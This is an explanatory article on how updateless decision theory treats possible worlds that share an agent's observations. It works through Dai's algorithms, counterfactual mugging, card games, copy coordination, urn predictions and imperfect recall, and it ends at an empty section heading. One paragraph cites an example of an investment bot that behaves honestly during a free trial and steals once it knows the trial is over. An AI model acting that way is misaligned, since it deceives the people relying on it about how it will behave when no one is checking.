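# How updateless decision theory treats possible worlds that share the agent's past observations

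## Policies, observations and possible worlds

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong. A UDT agent uses the beliefs it held before it learned anything to choose a rule for responding to everything it might learn, and then follows that rule. Under most other theories of choice, an agent first learns what it can about its situation and then picks the best act given what it has learned.

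Suppose the world could be one of two ways. In both, you have exactly the same memories and are standing at your front door, deciding whether to take an umbrella. It will rain this afternoon in only one of them, and you can't tell which one you are in because everything you could check is the same in both. The two worlds don't affect each other, but you reason in the same way from the same starting point in each, so whatever you decide, you decide in both. How should you weigh the two worlds against each other? And should you give any weight to worlds where you would remember something different, which your memories therefore rule out?

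### The terms

A possible world is one complete way things might be. An observation history is everything the agent has taken in so far, including its memories, treated as one input. The prior is the set of weights the agent gives to possible worlds before it takes any observation into account, and a judgement made using those weights is ex ante. Updating means dropping the worlds inconsistent with an observation and rescaling the weights of the rest, as Bayes' rule prescribes. An agent that updates before choosing, or a theory that prescribes doing so, is updateful.

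A policy is a function that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every possible observation history. The number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of histories. In the setting of *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post on turning UDT into an algorithm, an agent that receives one of two observations and chooses between two actions at each of five steps has 31 histories to plan for and more than two billion possible policies.

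An instance is one occurrence of the agent's decision procedure in a world, receiving some observation history. The people at the two doors are both instances. Each has exactly the history you have now, so both worlds are matching worlds. In a third world, you heard a storm warning on the radio at breakfast. No instance in that world has your present history, so it is a non-matching world.

A non-matching world can still depend on what you would do with your present history if it contains a predictor. A predictor is anything whose behaviour depends on what the agent does, or would do, given some history, so an ordinary card player can be one. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe a game in which Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. If she always shows a Low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is High. So what Bob concludes when she holds High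 depends on what she would have done with Low. If Alice wants to keep her card secret, she has to consider what she would do with both cards, whichever one she holds.

The two best-known rivals to UDT are causal and evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. A CDT agent treats anything its act cannot causally influence as fixed, including any prediction already made about it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, given the evidence that performing the act provides. An act can therefore rate higher because it is evidence of good things it does not cause.

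Both theories, in their usual forms, are updateful, and this can make an agent disagree with its earlier self. If it could commit early, it would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will later make. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory calls this dynamic inconsistency and presents UDT as a way to deal with it, because the agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make.

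### Dai's 2009 design

Updateless decision theory began as Dai's guess at the "timeless decision theory" that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been discussing on the forum without publishing the details. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai tried to combine the forum's ideas with some of his own. The name "updateless" came later. His first example was a puzzle already circulating on the forum, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), in which an agent's willingness to pay in one world earns it a reward in another.

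Dai asks the reader to take the place of a decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and receives a string of bits, X, which represents all of its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string, Y. The universe, on this picture, is itself a program that calls S as a subroutine somewhere in its run, much as a payroll program calls a routine to work out the tax. Nobody knows which program the universe is, so the designer gives S a list of world-programs to care about and a utility function over the ways in which they might all run. On receiving X, the algorithm does the following:

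1. It looks inside the world-programs and finds every place where one of them calls S with input X.
2. For each possible output Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X. It makes this supposition at all of those places together.
3. It forms a probability distribution over the ways the programs would then run. Dai hands this job to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, since no reasoner can always work out what a program will do.
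4. It multiplies the utility of each way of running by its probability, adds up the results, and returns the Y with the highest total.

In the umbrella case, the rainy program and the dry program both call S with the same X. When S evaluates "take it", it weighs both having an umbrella in the rain and carrying one unnecessarily in dry weather.

The search in step 1 can miss a routine that is written differently from S but always gives the same output for the same input, or one that agrees with S on only some inputs. The choice of Y also constrains these routines, and Dai includes such "logical consequences" in step 3. A predictor can enter the calculation this way. If it models S well enough, its behaviour varies with what S returns on X, even in a world where no instance of S ever receives X.

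S never removes a program from its list. If a program never calls S with X, and its run does not otherwise depend on the answer, then it adds the same amount to the total for every Y, and S can ignore it. Dai points out that S doesn't need to set the program's probability to zero and renormalize. Leaving such programs out can reproduce the effect of Bayes' rule, as explained later. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) describes the same procedure from the agent's side. The weights on universes never change. He writes that "You're all your copies at once", meaning that the agent finds all its copies that face the same decision and chooses for all of them.

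Dai acknowledged that his design had large gaps. It specified what to compute, but some of the hardest parts of the computation were missing. Nobody had a theory of the mathematical intuition subroutine, and he called maximizing expected utility under mathematical uncertainty a "temporary placeholder". He also left open how to translate a person's preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs.

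### The policy formula

The 2009 algorithm looks for the best output to the one input it has received. In February 2010 Dai changed it to look for the best policy as a whole, because the first version could fail to coordinate its answers to different inputs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. In the first, the score of output Y on input X is

Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

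and in the second, the score of policy f is

Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

Here E is one combined way for all the world-programs to run, and U(E) is its utility. M, the mathematical intuition, gives the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm answered X with Y or, in the second version, if it followed f. X does not appear in the second score, so the agent could do the whole calculation before receiving any input and then look up its answers.

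A further simplification is available when the agent's preferences about what happens in one world do not depend on what happens in another. Dai notes that one can then represent them by a probability distribution over the programs, together with a utility function for each. The score splits into one term per world, and UDT becomes:

**Choose the policy f that maximizes Σ_w P(w) · U(w, f), and output f(X).**

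- w ranges over possible worlds, non-matching ones included.
- P(w) is the prior weight of world w. It stays the same whatever the agent observes.
- f is a policy.
- U(w, f) is the utility of world w when every instance in w acts on f and every predictor in w responds to f. If the agent is unsure how w would go under f, this is an expected utility, with M supplying the probabilities.
- X is the agent's actual observation history, and f(X) is the action that f assigns to it.

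In the umbrella example, the prior weights are 0.2 for a rainy world without a radio warning, 0.6 for a dry world without one, and 0.2 for a rainy world with one. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 7 in any weather, while going without one has a utility of 10 if it is dry and 0 if it rains. With two possible histories, "no warning" and "warning", and two actions available after each, there are four policies.

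| No warning | Warning | Rainy world | Dry world | Warning world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | take | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| take | leave | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0 | 5.6 |
| leave | take | 0 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| leave | leave | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella only after a warning. You have heard none, so you leave it at home, even in the world where it rains. An updateful agent would do the same. Because there are no predictors, the term for the warning world depends only on what you do after a warning, so it doesn't affect your choice now.

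The formula takes the prior as given. Dai's setup leaves the choice of weights open, and cousin_it likewise holds that UDT can run on any prior, with a small special-purpose one for toy problems and one that favours simpler programs in the general case. Whatever the weights, somebody has to assign them in advance to every situation that might come up. Demski and Garrabrant observe that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, which holds in a Bayesian setting because the prior already contains them. *UDT1.01* objects that the problem statement includes a massive amount of data about the environment without explaining where the data came from.

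### Choosing a policy and not conditioning on observations

Descriptions of UDT often conflate the idea that the agent chooses a whole policy rather than a single act with the idea that it does not condition on its observations when it works out which option is best. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes the two.

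A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. A mechanised graph adds a second node to each variable, which stands for the rule that sets it. For a decision D, the extra node is the agent's decision rule, and with a single decision that amounts to its policy. A predictor's forecast then depends on the rule node, while the act itself depends on the rule together with whatever the agent sees. In this notation CDT picks the act d with the highest value of

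E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs],

the expected utility of setting D to d by intervention, given what the agent has observed. The updateless counterpart picks the rule f with the highest value of

E[U | do(rule = f)].

Two things have changed between these lines. The option is now a rule, and the observation has gone.

Choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough if you still condition on your observations. Suppose a reliable predictor sets two open boxes in front of you. One holds a thousand dollars, and the other holds a million only if the predictor foresaw that you would take that box alone on seeing it full. You see the million. If you now compare whole policies but condition on what you see, the second box is full in every world you consider, whichever policy you evaluate. Any policy that takes both boxes therefore comes out a thousand dollars ahead of one that takes the million alone,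 just as it would if you were comparing acts. The problem still links your policy to the contents of the box, but conditioning on the contents blocks that link. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that selecting a policy while conditioning on observations "will not have the desired effect", and they find it hard even to construct a reasonable problem where it would differ from selecting an act. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy-selection".

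An agent that ignored its observations but still chose a bare act would also fail, because it would have to do the same thing in every situation. In the umbrella table, it could follow only the policies in the first and last rows, and neither is the best. Dai's 2009 algorithm doesn't choose a whole policy either, but it avoids this problem because its options have the form "return Y on input X", which leaves its answers to other inputs open. The algorithm uses X only to pick out which entry of the policy to settle or look up, never as evidence about which worlds to drop. *UDT1.01* summarizes this as "Observations are for locating yourself".

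MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by whether they are updateless and by how they connect an option to its consequences: by evidence, by physical causation, or by a "logical" causation in which changing what a piece of code returns changes it for every system that runs the same code. This gives six theories. In the case of the open boxes, all three updateful theories take both boxes and all three updateless ones take only the million, so the choice there depends on whether the theory is updateless, not on which notion of dependence it uses.

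The grid also helps to place UDT among related theories. According to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, agents following timeless decision theory decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation that they implement. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* builds the theory as an extension of causal decision networks. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later presented functional decision theory, which has since replaced timeless decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues class functional decision theory as updateless with logical causation. Dai leaned instead towards conditioning, as in EDT. It is hard to say how far this separates UDT from functional decision theory, since neither has a full formal definition, but MacDermott and colleagues think both are meant to use the same notion of dependence.

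## Which possible worlds a choice can affect

The policy formula sums over every world in the prior. But an agent with history X needs only one entry of its policy, the action f(X), and worlds differ in how they depend on that entry.

In a matching world, an instance of the agent acts directly on the entry f(X). A non-matching world is *dependent* if it contains a predictor that responds to f(X), and *independent* if nothing in it varies with f(X), as in the world where you heard the storm warning.

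A world's label depends on the agent's history. If you had heard the warning, the warning world would match and the other two would be independent. If an agent can't tell whether a non-matching world is dependent, it is safer to keep that world in the calculation, because leaving out a dependent world may lead to the wrong action, while keeping an independent one only wastes effort.

### Why independent worlds drop out

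Let a be a candidate action for history X, and let g be the rest of the policy, meaning its actions for all other histories. The value of the whole policy is

V(a, g) = Σ_matching P(w) · U(w, a, g) + Σ_dependent P(w) · U(w, a, g) + Σ_independent P(w) · U(w, g).

The action a does not appear in the last sum, so that sum is constant as long as g stays fixed. It therefore cancels when the agent subtracts one action's value from another's.

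In the umbrella example, suppose you would take the umbrella after a warning. The warning world then adds 1.4 to the total whatever you do without a warning. If there is no warning, taking the umbrella scores 7.0 and leaving it scores 7.4. Excluding the warning world lowers these scores to 5.6 and 6.0, but the gap is still 0.4. The gap would stay the same even if every utility in the warning world were a thousand times larger. Dai's algorithm can therefore skip such a world, even though its probability is still 0.2.

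A dependent world doesn't cancel in this way, because its utility changes with a. So UDT can recommend a choice that an updateful agent would reject.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

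Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons to pay. You heard about the game only after the toss, so you couldn't commit to paying beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so you can't justify paying by assuming that a version of you in another branch gets the prize.

The relevant entry of the policy is what you do when Omega says "tails" and asks for $100. Each world has a prior weight of 0.5.

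| When asked | Tails world | Heads world | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50 | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | $4,950 |
| refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you update on tails, the heads world gets a weight of 0 and the tails world a weight of 1. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing $0, so an updateful agent refuses, while a UDT agent pays. Whether one ought to pay is disputed, and this arithmetic doesn't settle it.

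The heads world does not share your observations, since nobody there hears that the coin landed tails or has to decide whether to hand over $100. This assumes that Omega predicts your choice by calculating facts about you. If Omega instead simulates a copy of you, the heads world contains someone who shares your observations. Without such a copy, the heads world matters to your choice only because what Omega does there depends on what you would do in the tails world.

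Suppose instead that Omega gives the agent $10,000 on heads whatever it would have done on tails. Before the coin flip, refusing to pay is then worth $5,000 in expectation, and paying is worth $4,950, so a UDT agent keeps its money. The heads world is as likely and as lucrative as before, but the agent's choice no longer affects it. So in the original problem, a UDT agent pays because its answer affects what happens in the heads world, not out of a general concern for how well things go in worlds it has ruled out.

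*Towards a New Decision Theory* swaps heads and tails in the problem, but Dai's program for it has the same structure. In one branch, the program calls S and takes $100 from the agent's balance if S says to pay. The other branch calls a prediction routine instead of running S on a request for money, and adds $10,000 if the routine returns "pay". To evaluate that branch, the agent has to examine the routine and estimate how closely its result matches what S would do.

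The prediction doesn't have to be very good. Let d be the difference between the probability that Omega predicts payment if you would pay and the probability that it does so if you would refuse. Paying is better ex ante when

0.5 × $10,000 × d > 0.5 × $100,

which means when d is greater than 0.01. If Omega is right 51 per cent of the time about payers and refusers alike, d is 0.02. Paying is then worth $2,500 and refusing is worth $2,450. The coin could be quite unfair, too. With a perfect predictor, a UDT agent pays as long as the prior probability of heads is above 1 in 101.

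CDT and EDT agents would both commit to the deal if asked early enough, and LessWrong's entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, explains when each would start to refuse. Suppose Omega predicts you by scanning you and running a simulation. A CDT agent would commit to paying if given the chance before the scan, because its commitment would then affect the simulation. After the scan it would refuse, even if it did not yet know how the coin had landed, because it could no longer affect the simulation. An EDT agent would still commit at that stage, provided it believes its decision is strongly correlated with the simulation's. It would refuse only after updating on the news that the coin landed tails. In both cases the entry assumes that the agent doesn't suspect it might be the simulation.

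Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general reason why choosing the best policy in advance does better. Whatever an updateful agent would do after each possible observation is itself a policy, so an agent that compares all policies can pick that one if it is the best. But the best policy may include an action that looks bad after the observation, which an updateful agent would not take. They add that the two methods often agree, and that acting on one's observations in the usual way is usually the best policy. The advantage is an average under the prior, and the agent that pays is still $100 poorer in the tails world.

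### A rival to Omega

In a reply to Nesov's post, a reader proposed another being, No-mega, who never asks you for anything. No-mega predicts whether you would have paid if Omega had asked you for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused. The world with No-mega is also a non-matching, dependent world, but it favors refusing Omega instead of paying.

The commenters combined the two beings in one problem. A magic box releases No-mega with probability p and otherwise releases Omega, who then tosses the coin. With Nesov's stakes, before the box opens, paying has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p. Paying is better if p is below about 0.33. If p is 0.4, for example, paying is worth $2,970 and refusing is worth $4,000.

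Suppose p is 0.4, you have opened the box, and Omega has come out and announced tails. A UDT agent still counts the heads world and the No-mega world at their prior weights, and it refuses to pay because No-mega was likely enough to outweigh Omega's offer. Some commenters thought that No-mega no longer mattered, because Omega was now certainly real and No-mega was still only a possibility. But that argument uses probabilities from after the observation, which make the heads world irrelevant too. An updateful agent uses those probabilities, so it ignores both worlds and refuses because paying costs $100. So a UDT agent doesn't always pay in counterfactual mugging. Its choice depends on which predictors its prior includes and how probable each one is. If the prior gives No-mega a very low probability and Omega a much higher one, the agent pays.

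Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. He would therefore get the $10,000 only if No-mega predicts what he would do knowing about No-mega, not what he would do without that knowledge. Those two states of knowledge are different histories, and a policy can give a different action for each. If a predictor examines only the policy's action for one history, its world depends only on that action.

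### A card game with an ordinary predictor

The problem in counterfactual mugging doesn't depend on having a strange predictor. It also arises in the card game from *Embedded Agency*, where the predictor is another player who reasons well.

Alice's card is equally likely to be High or Low. After she shows or hides it, Bob announces his probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by announcing his true estimate. He is good at reasoning about Alice, but he is in the next room and can't read her face. They play once, and Alice sees that her card is Low.

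If she shows a Low card, Bob announces 0 and she loses nothing, which is her best possible result. But if she always showed Low cards, Bob could infer that any card she hid was High. Her four policies compare as follows, assuming Bob knows which one she follows.

| With Low | With High | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| show | show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| show | hide | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
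| hide | show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| hide | hide | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Hiding both cards is best because Alice's loss is the square of Bob's announcement. Bob's announcements average 1/2 under any policy, since he correctly believes that half the cards are High, so her expected loss is 1/4 plus the variance of his announcements. Any policy that gives him information about her card makes his announcements vary and costs her money. If she hides both cards, he always announces 1/2, so the variance is zero.

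Demski and Garrabrant call this game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with Alice's Low card corresponding to tails. If she hides it, she loses 25 cents in the world she is in, but her loss in the world where she drew High falls from a dollar to 25 cents. Nobody has offered her a deal, but the High world is still a dependent world because she wants to keep a secret from someone who understands her.

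As with Omega, the result depends on how well the other party can model the agent. If Bob always announced 1/2 on a hidden card, without thinking about Alice, her best policy would be to show Low and hide High, for an expected loss of 12.5 cents. She should then show the Low card she is holding, as an updateful Alice would.

Alice can also go wrong if she decides what to do with each card separately. Suppose she assumes that she would show a High card. Then only the first and third rows of the table remain, and they have the same expected loss. Hiding the Low card lowers her expected loss only if she would also hide the High card.

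### Why Dai changed the algorithm in 2010

Dai's first algorithm had similar trouble coordinating its answers to different inputs. In his example, Omega copies you and shows each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Consider the copy with number 1. To work out what happens if it answers A, the 2009 algorithm needs to know what that answer implies about the other copy, which is running the same code on the input 2. There are two simple possibilities:

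- Answering A to 1 implies answering A to 2. By symmetry, answering B to 1 implies answering B to 2. Both outputs then appear to win nothing.
- Answering A to 1 implies answering B to 2, and the other way round. Both outputs then appear to win $10, so the algorithm is indifferent and might as well output A. But the other copy goes through the same reasoning and also outputs A, so they both get nothing.

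The problem is that the algorithm can see that the two answers are connected but has no way to choose the pair of them.

The corrected version compares whole policies. Of the four possible policies, the two that win are to output A for 1 and B for 2, or B for 1 and A for 2. These are equally good, so the algorithm needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first on the list. Both copies run the same calculation without using their numbers, so they choose the same policy. Each copy looks up its own number only after that, and one outputs A while the other outputs B. This relies on the copies sharing their code and preferences, since two differently built agents might break the tie differently.

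The 2009 algorithm can succeed here if its designer chooses a suitable mathematical intuition M. In McAllister's formal version, M can be any function that assigns probabilities summing to one for each input and output. With an M on which answering 1 with A wins and answering 2 with B wins, the agent would get the $10. But to write that M, the designer must first decide which copy should do what, whereas an agent that compares policies can decide this itself.

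The connected answers can also belong to different possible worlds. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which you toss a coin, show the agent the result, and ask it to choose $10 or $20. You also simulate what it would have chosen after the other result. The agent gets the amount it chose if the two choices match, and nothing otherwise. Each world is therefore a dependent world for an agent in the other. Choosing $20 after both results is best, but suppose the agent treats its choice after the other result as independent of its current one, and assigns probability q to that other choice being $20. Choosing $20 now then has an expected value of $20 × q, and choosing $10 has one of $10 × (1 − q). If q is below one third, the agent chooses $10, so its expectation that it would choose $10 can be self-fulfilling. The corrected algorithm compares the four policies directly and chooses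 $20.

The earlier result that independent worlds cancel holds only while the rest of the policy stays fixed, so it can fail when an agent chooses a whole policy. For example, the prior might give half its weight to the world of the copies with numbers and half to a world with a single agent, who sees the number 2 and gets $1 for answering A. Nobody in the second world sees the number 1, and nothing there depends on how the agent would respond to it, so that world is independent for a copy that sees 1. But it still breaks the tie, because the best policy is now to answer A to 2, which collects the extra dollar, and therefore B to 1. A copy that sees 1 should then output B because of a world that its output can't affect.

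This can happen only when the best answer to one history depends on the answer to another. In the umbrella example it doesn't, so you can work out what to do when there is no warning and ignore the world where there is one.

### Copies with identical inputs

Without the numbers, both copies have exactly the same history. A deterministic policy then has only one entry for both, so they both choose A or both choose B, and they win nothing. Comparing whole policies doesn't help, because every deterministic policy has this result.

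They can do better by randomizing, if each has an independent source of randomness. Suppose the policy is to choose A with probability q. The copies then choose differently with probability 2q(1 − q), and each wins $20 × q(1 − q) on average. At q = 0.9 that is $1.80. The best value is q = 1/2, which gives each copy $5 on average, half of what the numbered copies get for certain.

Game theorists study the same structure in problems where a player forgets what it knew or did. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, a 2026 paper, describes such problems with information sets, which group the points that the player can't tell apart. A strategy assigns one probability distribution over actions to each set, and finding the best strategy means maximizing a polynomial in those probabilities. The identical copies share one information set, so their polynomial has one variable, q. The numbered copies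 have two sets and two variables, q₁ and q₂. Their chance of choosing differently is q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁), which reaches 1 when one variable is 1 and the other is 0.

The identical copies also have to randomize separately, at the moment of choice. If they used a single coin toss to pick a deterministic policy for both of them, they would still always match and win nothing. *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010) states the general fact that randomizing over whole plans and randomizing at each decision can produce the same outcomes with perfect recall, but with imperfect recall some outcomes are available only through one of the two methods.

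*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* contrasts the mismatching game with one in which two exact copies win by making the same choice of heads or tails. In the matching game, a copy is the ideal partner because any deterministic rule wins every time, even "pick whichever comes first in the alphabet". Swapping the names of heads and tails for just one player turns either game into the other. But the copies could use that swap only if they could tell which of them it applied to, and they can't because their inputs are identical.

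## When weighing all worlds gives the same answer as updating

In most everyday decisions, nothing in the worlds you have ruled out depends on what you are about to do. UDT then picks the same action as an agent that updates, even though it never drops a world or rescales a weight. The proof rests on several assumptions, and the two agents can disagree only when at least one of those assumptions fails.

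### The derivation

Take an agent with history X, and hold the rest of its policy, g, fixed. If there are no dependent worlds, the value of taking action a after X is

V(a, g) = Σ_matching P(w) · U(w, a, g) + C,

where C is the contribution of the independent worlds and is the same for every a. Let P(X) be the total prior weight of the matching worlds, which is the ex ante probability of receiving X. Bayes' rule gives each matching world the posterior weight P(w | X) = P(w) / P(X), and gives every other world zero. Replacing P(w) with P(X) · P(w | X) gives

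V(a, g) = P(X) · Σ_matching P(w | X) · U(w, a, g) + C.

The sum is now the posterior expected utility of a, which is what an updateful agent maximizes. Multiplying every action's score by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change their order, so both agents rank the actions the same way. If one matching world starts with four times the weight of another, it counts four times as much in both calculations.

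For example, suppose 80 per cent of the balls in urn A and 20 per cent of those in urn B are red, and the rest are white. A fair coin flip determines which urn you draw from. You see the ball's colour and may then place a bet that wins 1 if the urn is A and loses 2 if it is B. Say the ball is red.

| World | Prior weight | Weight after updating on red | Payoff of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|
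| urn A, red ball | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| urn B, red ball | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2 |
| urn A, white ball | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| urn B, white ball | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

After a red ball, betting is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 with the prior weights and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 with the posterior weights. The first value is half the second because the probability of drawing red is 0.5. Not betting is worth zero either way, so both agents bet. After a white ball, betting is worth −0.7 with the prior weights and −1.4 with the posterior weights, so both agents decline.

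The smaller number, 0.2, is what the rule "bet after red" is worth to someone who hasn't drawn yet and will see a white ball half the time. The same weighting applies to costs. If placing the bet after a red ball carries a fee of 0.3, you pay it only in the red worlds, so its ex ante cost is 0.15. The bet is still worth taking, because the cost to compare with 0.2 is 0.15, not the full fee.

### What the derivation assumes

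The argument uses five conditions:

1. No non-matching world depends on the action. Suppose that someone who can predict you charges you 0.5 whenever you draw white, but only if you would have bet after red. The white worlds have a total weight of 0.5, so the charge costs 0.25 ex ante, and the rule "bet after red" is now worth −0.05. A UDT agent holding a red ball declines. An updateful agent holding the same ball still expects to gain 0.4, and bets.
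2. The action does not affect which worlds match. If it does, P(X) differs from one action to another and is no longer a common factor. This happens with the open boxes described earlier, where your policy helps to determine whether you see a million dollars.
3. Each matching world holds one instance with history X. If a world holds two, an updateful agent first has to decide whether to count that world once or twice.
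4. The agent can settle its answers to different histories separately. The copies who see the numbers 1 and 2 can't do this. The derivation still holds for any fixed g, but if g is badly chosen, both methods will agree on an action that merely fits a bad policy.
5. Total value is a weighted sum over worlds. An agent that cares how its fortunes in one world compare with those in another has no separate term for each world to rescale.

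These conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. If the predictor in the first condition charges only 0.1, the ex ante cost is 0.05 and both agents still bet. They disagree only when the charge exceeds 0.4.

### Dai's ten-ball urn

Dai included an urn example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* to show that his algorithm, S, can reproduce Bayesian reasoning. The urn holds five red and five white balls, which a program draws one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the program gives S the list of colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. Each prediction scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour that came up, so a confident correct prediction scores close to 0 and a prediction of 1/2 scores −1.

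The possible worlds are the 10! = 3,628,800 equally weighted orders in which the balls could come out. A policy assigns a prediction to each of the 671 colour sequences that S might see before a draw. S looks for the policy with the highest average score over all the orders.

Take the history "one red ball". It occurs in 1,814,400 orders. The second ball is red in 806,400 of them and white in the other 1,008,000. If the policy's prediction for this history is q, its contribution to the total score is

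806,400 · log₂ q + 1,008,000 · log₂(1 − q).

This is highest when q = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. An updateful agent gets the same number by discarding the orders that begin with white and counting four red balls among the nine that remain. S keeps those orders in its calculation, but its prediction after a red ball earns nothing in them, so they don't affect q. By the same reasoning, the best prediction is 1/2 before the first draw, and after any possible sequence of draws it is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left.

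The example satisfies all five conditions. Predictions don't affect the balls, and what S would predict after a red doesn't affect anything in an order that begins with white. S runs ten times in each world, but its input is one item longer each time, so no history occurs twice. The scores are also added together, so S can choose each prediction without considering the others.

In Dai's sample run, the predicted probability of red starts at 0.5, drops to 0.444 and then 0.375 as two red balls are drawn, and reaches zero once all five red balls are gone. The final score is about −7.98. Every other order gives the same total, because the best policy's predictions multiply to 1/252 for each of the 252 equally likely colour sequences. Always predicting 1/2 would score −10.

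S can find the rule by deduction. Dai's brute-force alternative is to generate random functions from histories to predictions and compute the average score of each until one comes close to the best. Neither method conditions on an observation. Here the best prediction at each history doesn't depend on the predictions at others, so S can also search one history at a time instead of searching whole policies.

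### Perfect recall

Game theory has a well-known version of this result for a single player who moves through a tree of events, where chance decides some branchings and the player decides the others. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) say that a player has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it knew or did, if any two points it can't tell apart have the same record of past information sets and actions.

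In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set it reaches with positive probability, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff. With perfect recall, a strategy is ex ante optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

An optimal strategy passes the test. The possible endings divide into those that pass through an information set X and those that don't. As in the derivation above, the first group contributes the probability of reaching X times the posterior expected payoff there. If another way of continuing from X had a higher posterior expected payoff, the player could adopt it from X onwards. This would change nothing in the other endings, since a player with perfect recall always knows whether it has passed through X. The new strategy would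 therefore be better overall, so the old one could not have been optimal.

The result still holds when later choices affect the value of earlier ones, so the fourth condition above is stricter than it needs to be. For example, whether to board a train can depend on what you would do when you arrive. If you will remember boarding, you can work out the later choice first and then use it to decide whether to board.

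The result does not allow for Omega, because a choice in the tree affects only the branches below it, and in counterfactual mugging the heads branch does not lie below the choice made on tails. The result can also fail when there are other players who anticipate the decision maker. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice considers letting an investment bot handle her money after a free trial. A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over behaves honestly throughout, because cheating might get it caught during the trial. A bot with perfect recall would behave honestly during the trial and then steal the money. Alice can foresee this and declines to use it, which leaves both of them worse off than if the bot couldn't remember.

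Economists use two properties to describe the ordinary agreement between planning and updating. Dynamic consistency means that a plan that was best beforehand remains best after new information arrives. Consequentialism, in this sense, means that events that did not happen have no bearing on the choice. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that expected utility with Bayesian updating is compatible with both. People who treat unknown odds differently from known ones have to give up at least one. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from a set of axioms and proves how they relate to dynamic consistency. In counterfactual mugging, even an ordinary expected utility maximizer must either violate consequentialism by paying or violate dynamic consistency by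 refusing.

### What forgetting changes

An agent's observation history includes its memories, but only those it still has. Here is an example from Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), with its chance move turned into a coin toss. You can take 3 and stop, or play a game. If you play, you see a fair coin land and can either leave with 2 or go on. If you go on, you forget how the coin landed and have to name the side. A correct answer pays 5 for heads and 6 for tails, and a wrong one pays nothing.

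The best plan is to play, leave after heads, go on after tails, and say "tails". It is worth (2 + 6) / 2 = 4. But once you have seen heads, following the plan means leaving with 2, and you would get 5 if you could go on and say "heads". So by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition the best plan is not time consistent, and neither is any other plan in this problem.

Battigalli finds this hard to make sense of. When you have to name the side, you will have forgotten the coin and will have no sign that you departed from the plan, so you will assume you followed it and say "tails". Going on after heads would then earn you nothing, so you should leave. Battigalli proposes a weaker test, which lets you change your action at one information set while you expect to follow the plan everywhere else it leads. Every optimal strategy passes this test, with or without perfect recall.

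Some inferior strategies pass it too. Suppose you plan to go on after heads, leave after tails, and say "heads". Each step is the best available given the rest of the plan, but the whole plan is worth only (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5. An agent that updates and checks its actions one at a time could keep this plan indefinitely, while an agent that compares whole policies finds the one worth 4. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) has a similar case, in which the best plan is worth just under 2.5 but a plan worth 2 also passes when the player checks each information set separately.

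The copies with different numbers have the same difficulty, although neither has forgotten anything. Battigalli recalls that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated a pair of bridge partners as one forgetful player, since each partner acts without knowing everything the other knows. Two copies that can't communicate are the same kind of team.

### Histories with zero prior probability

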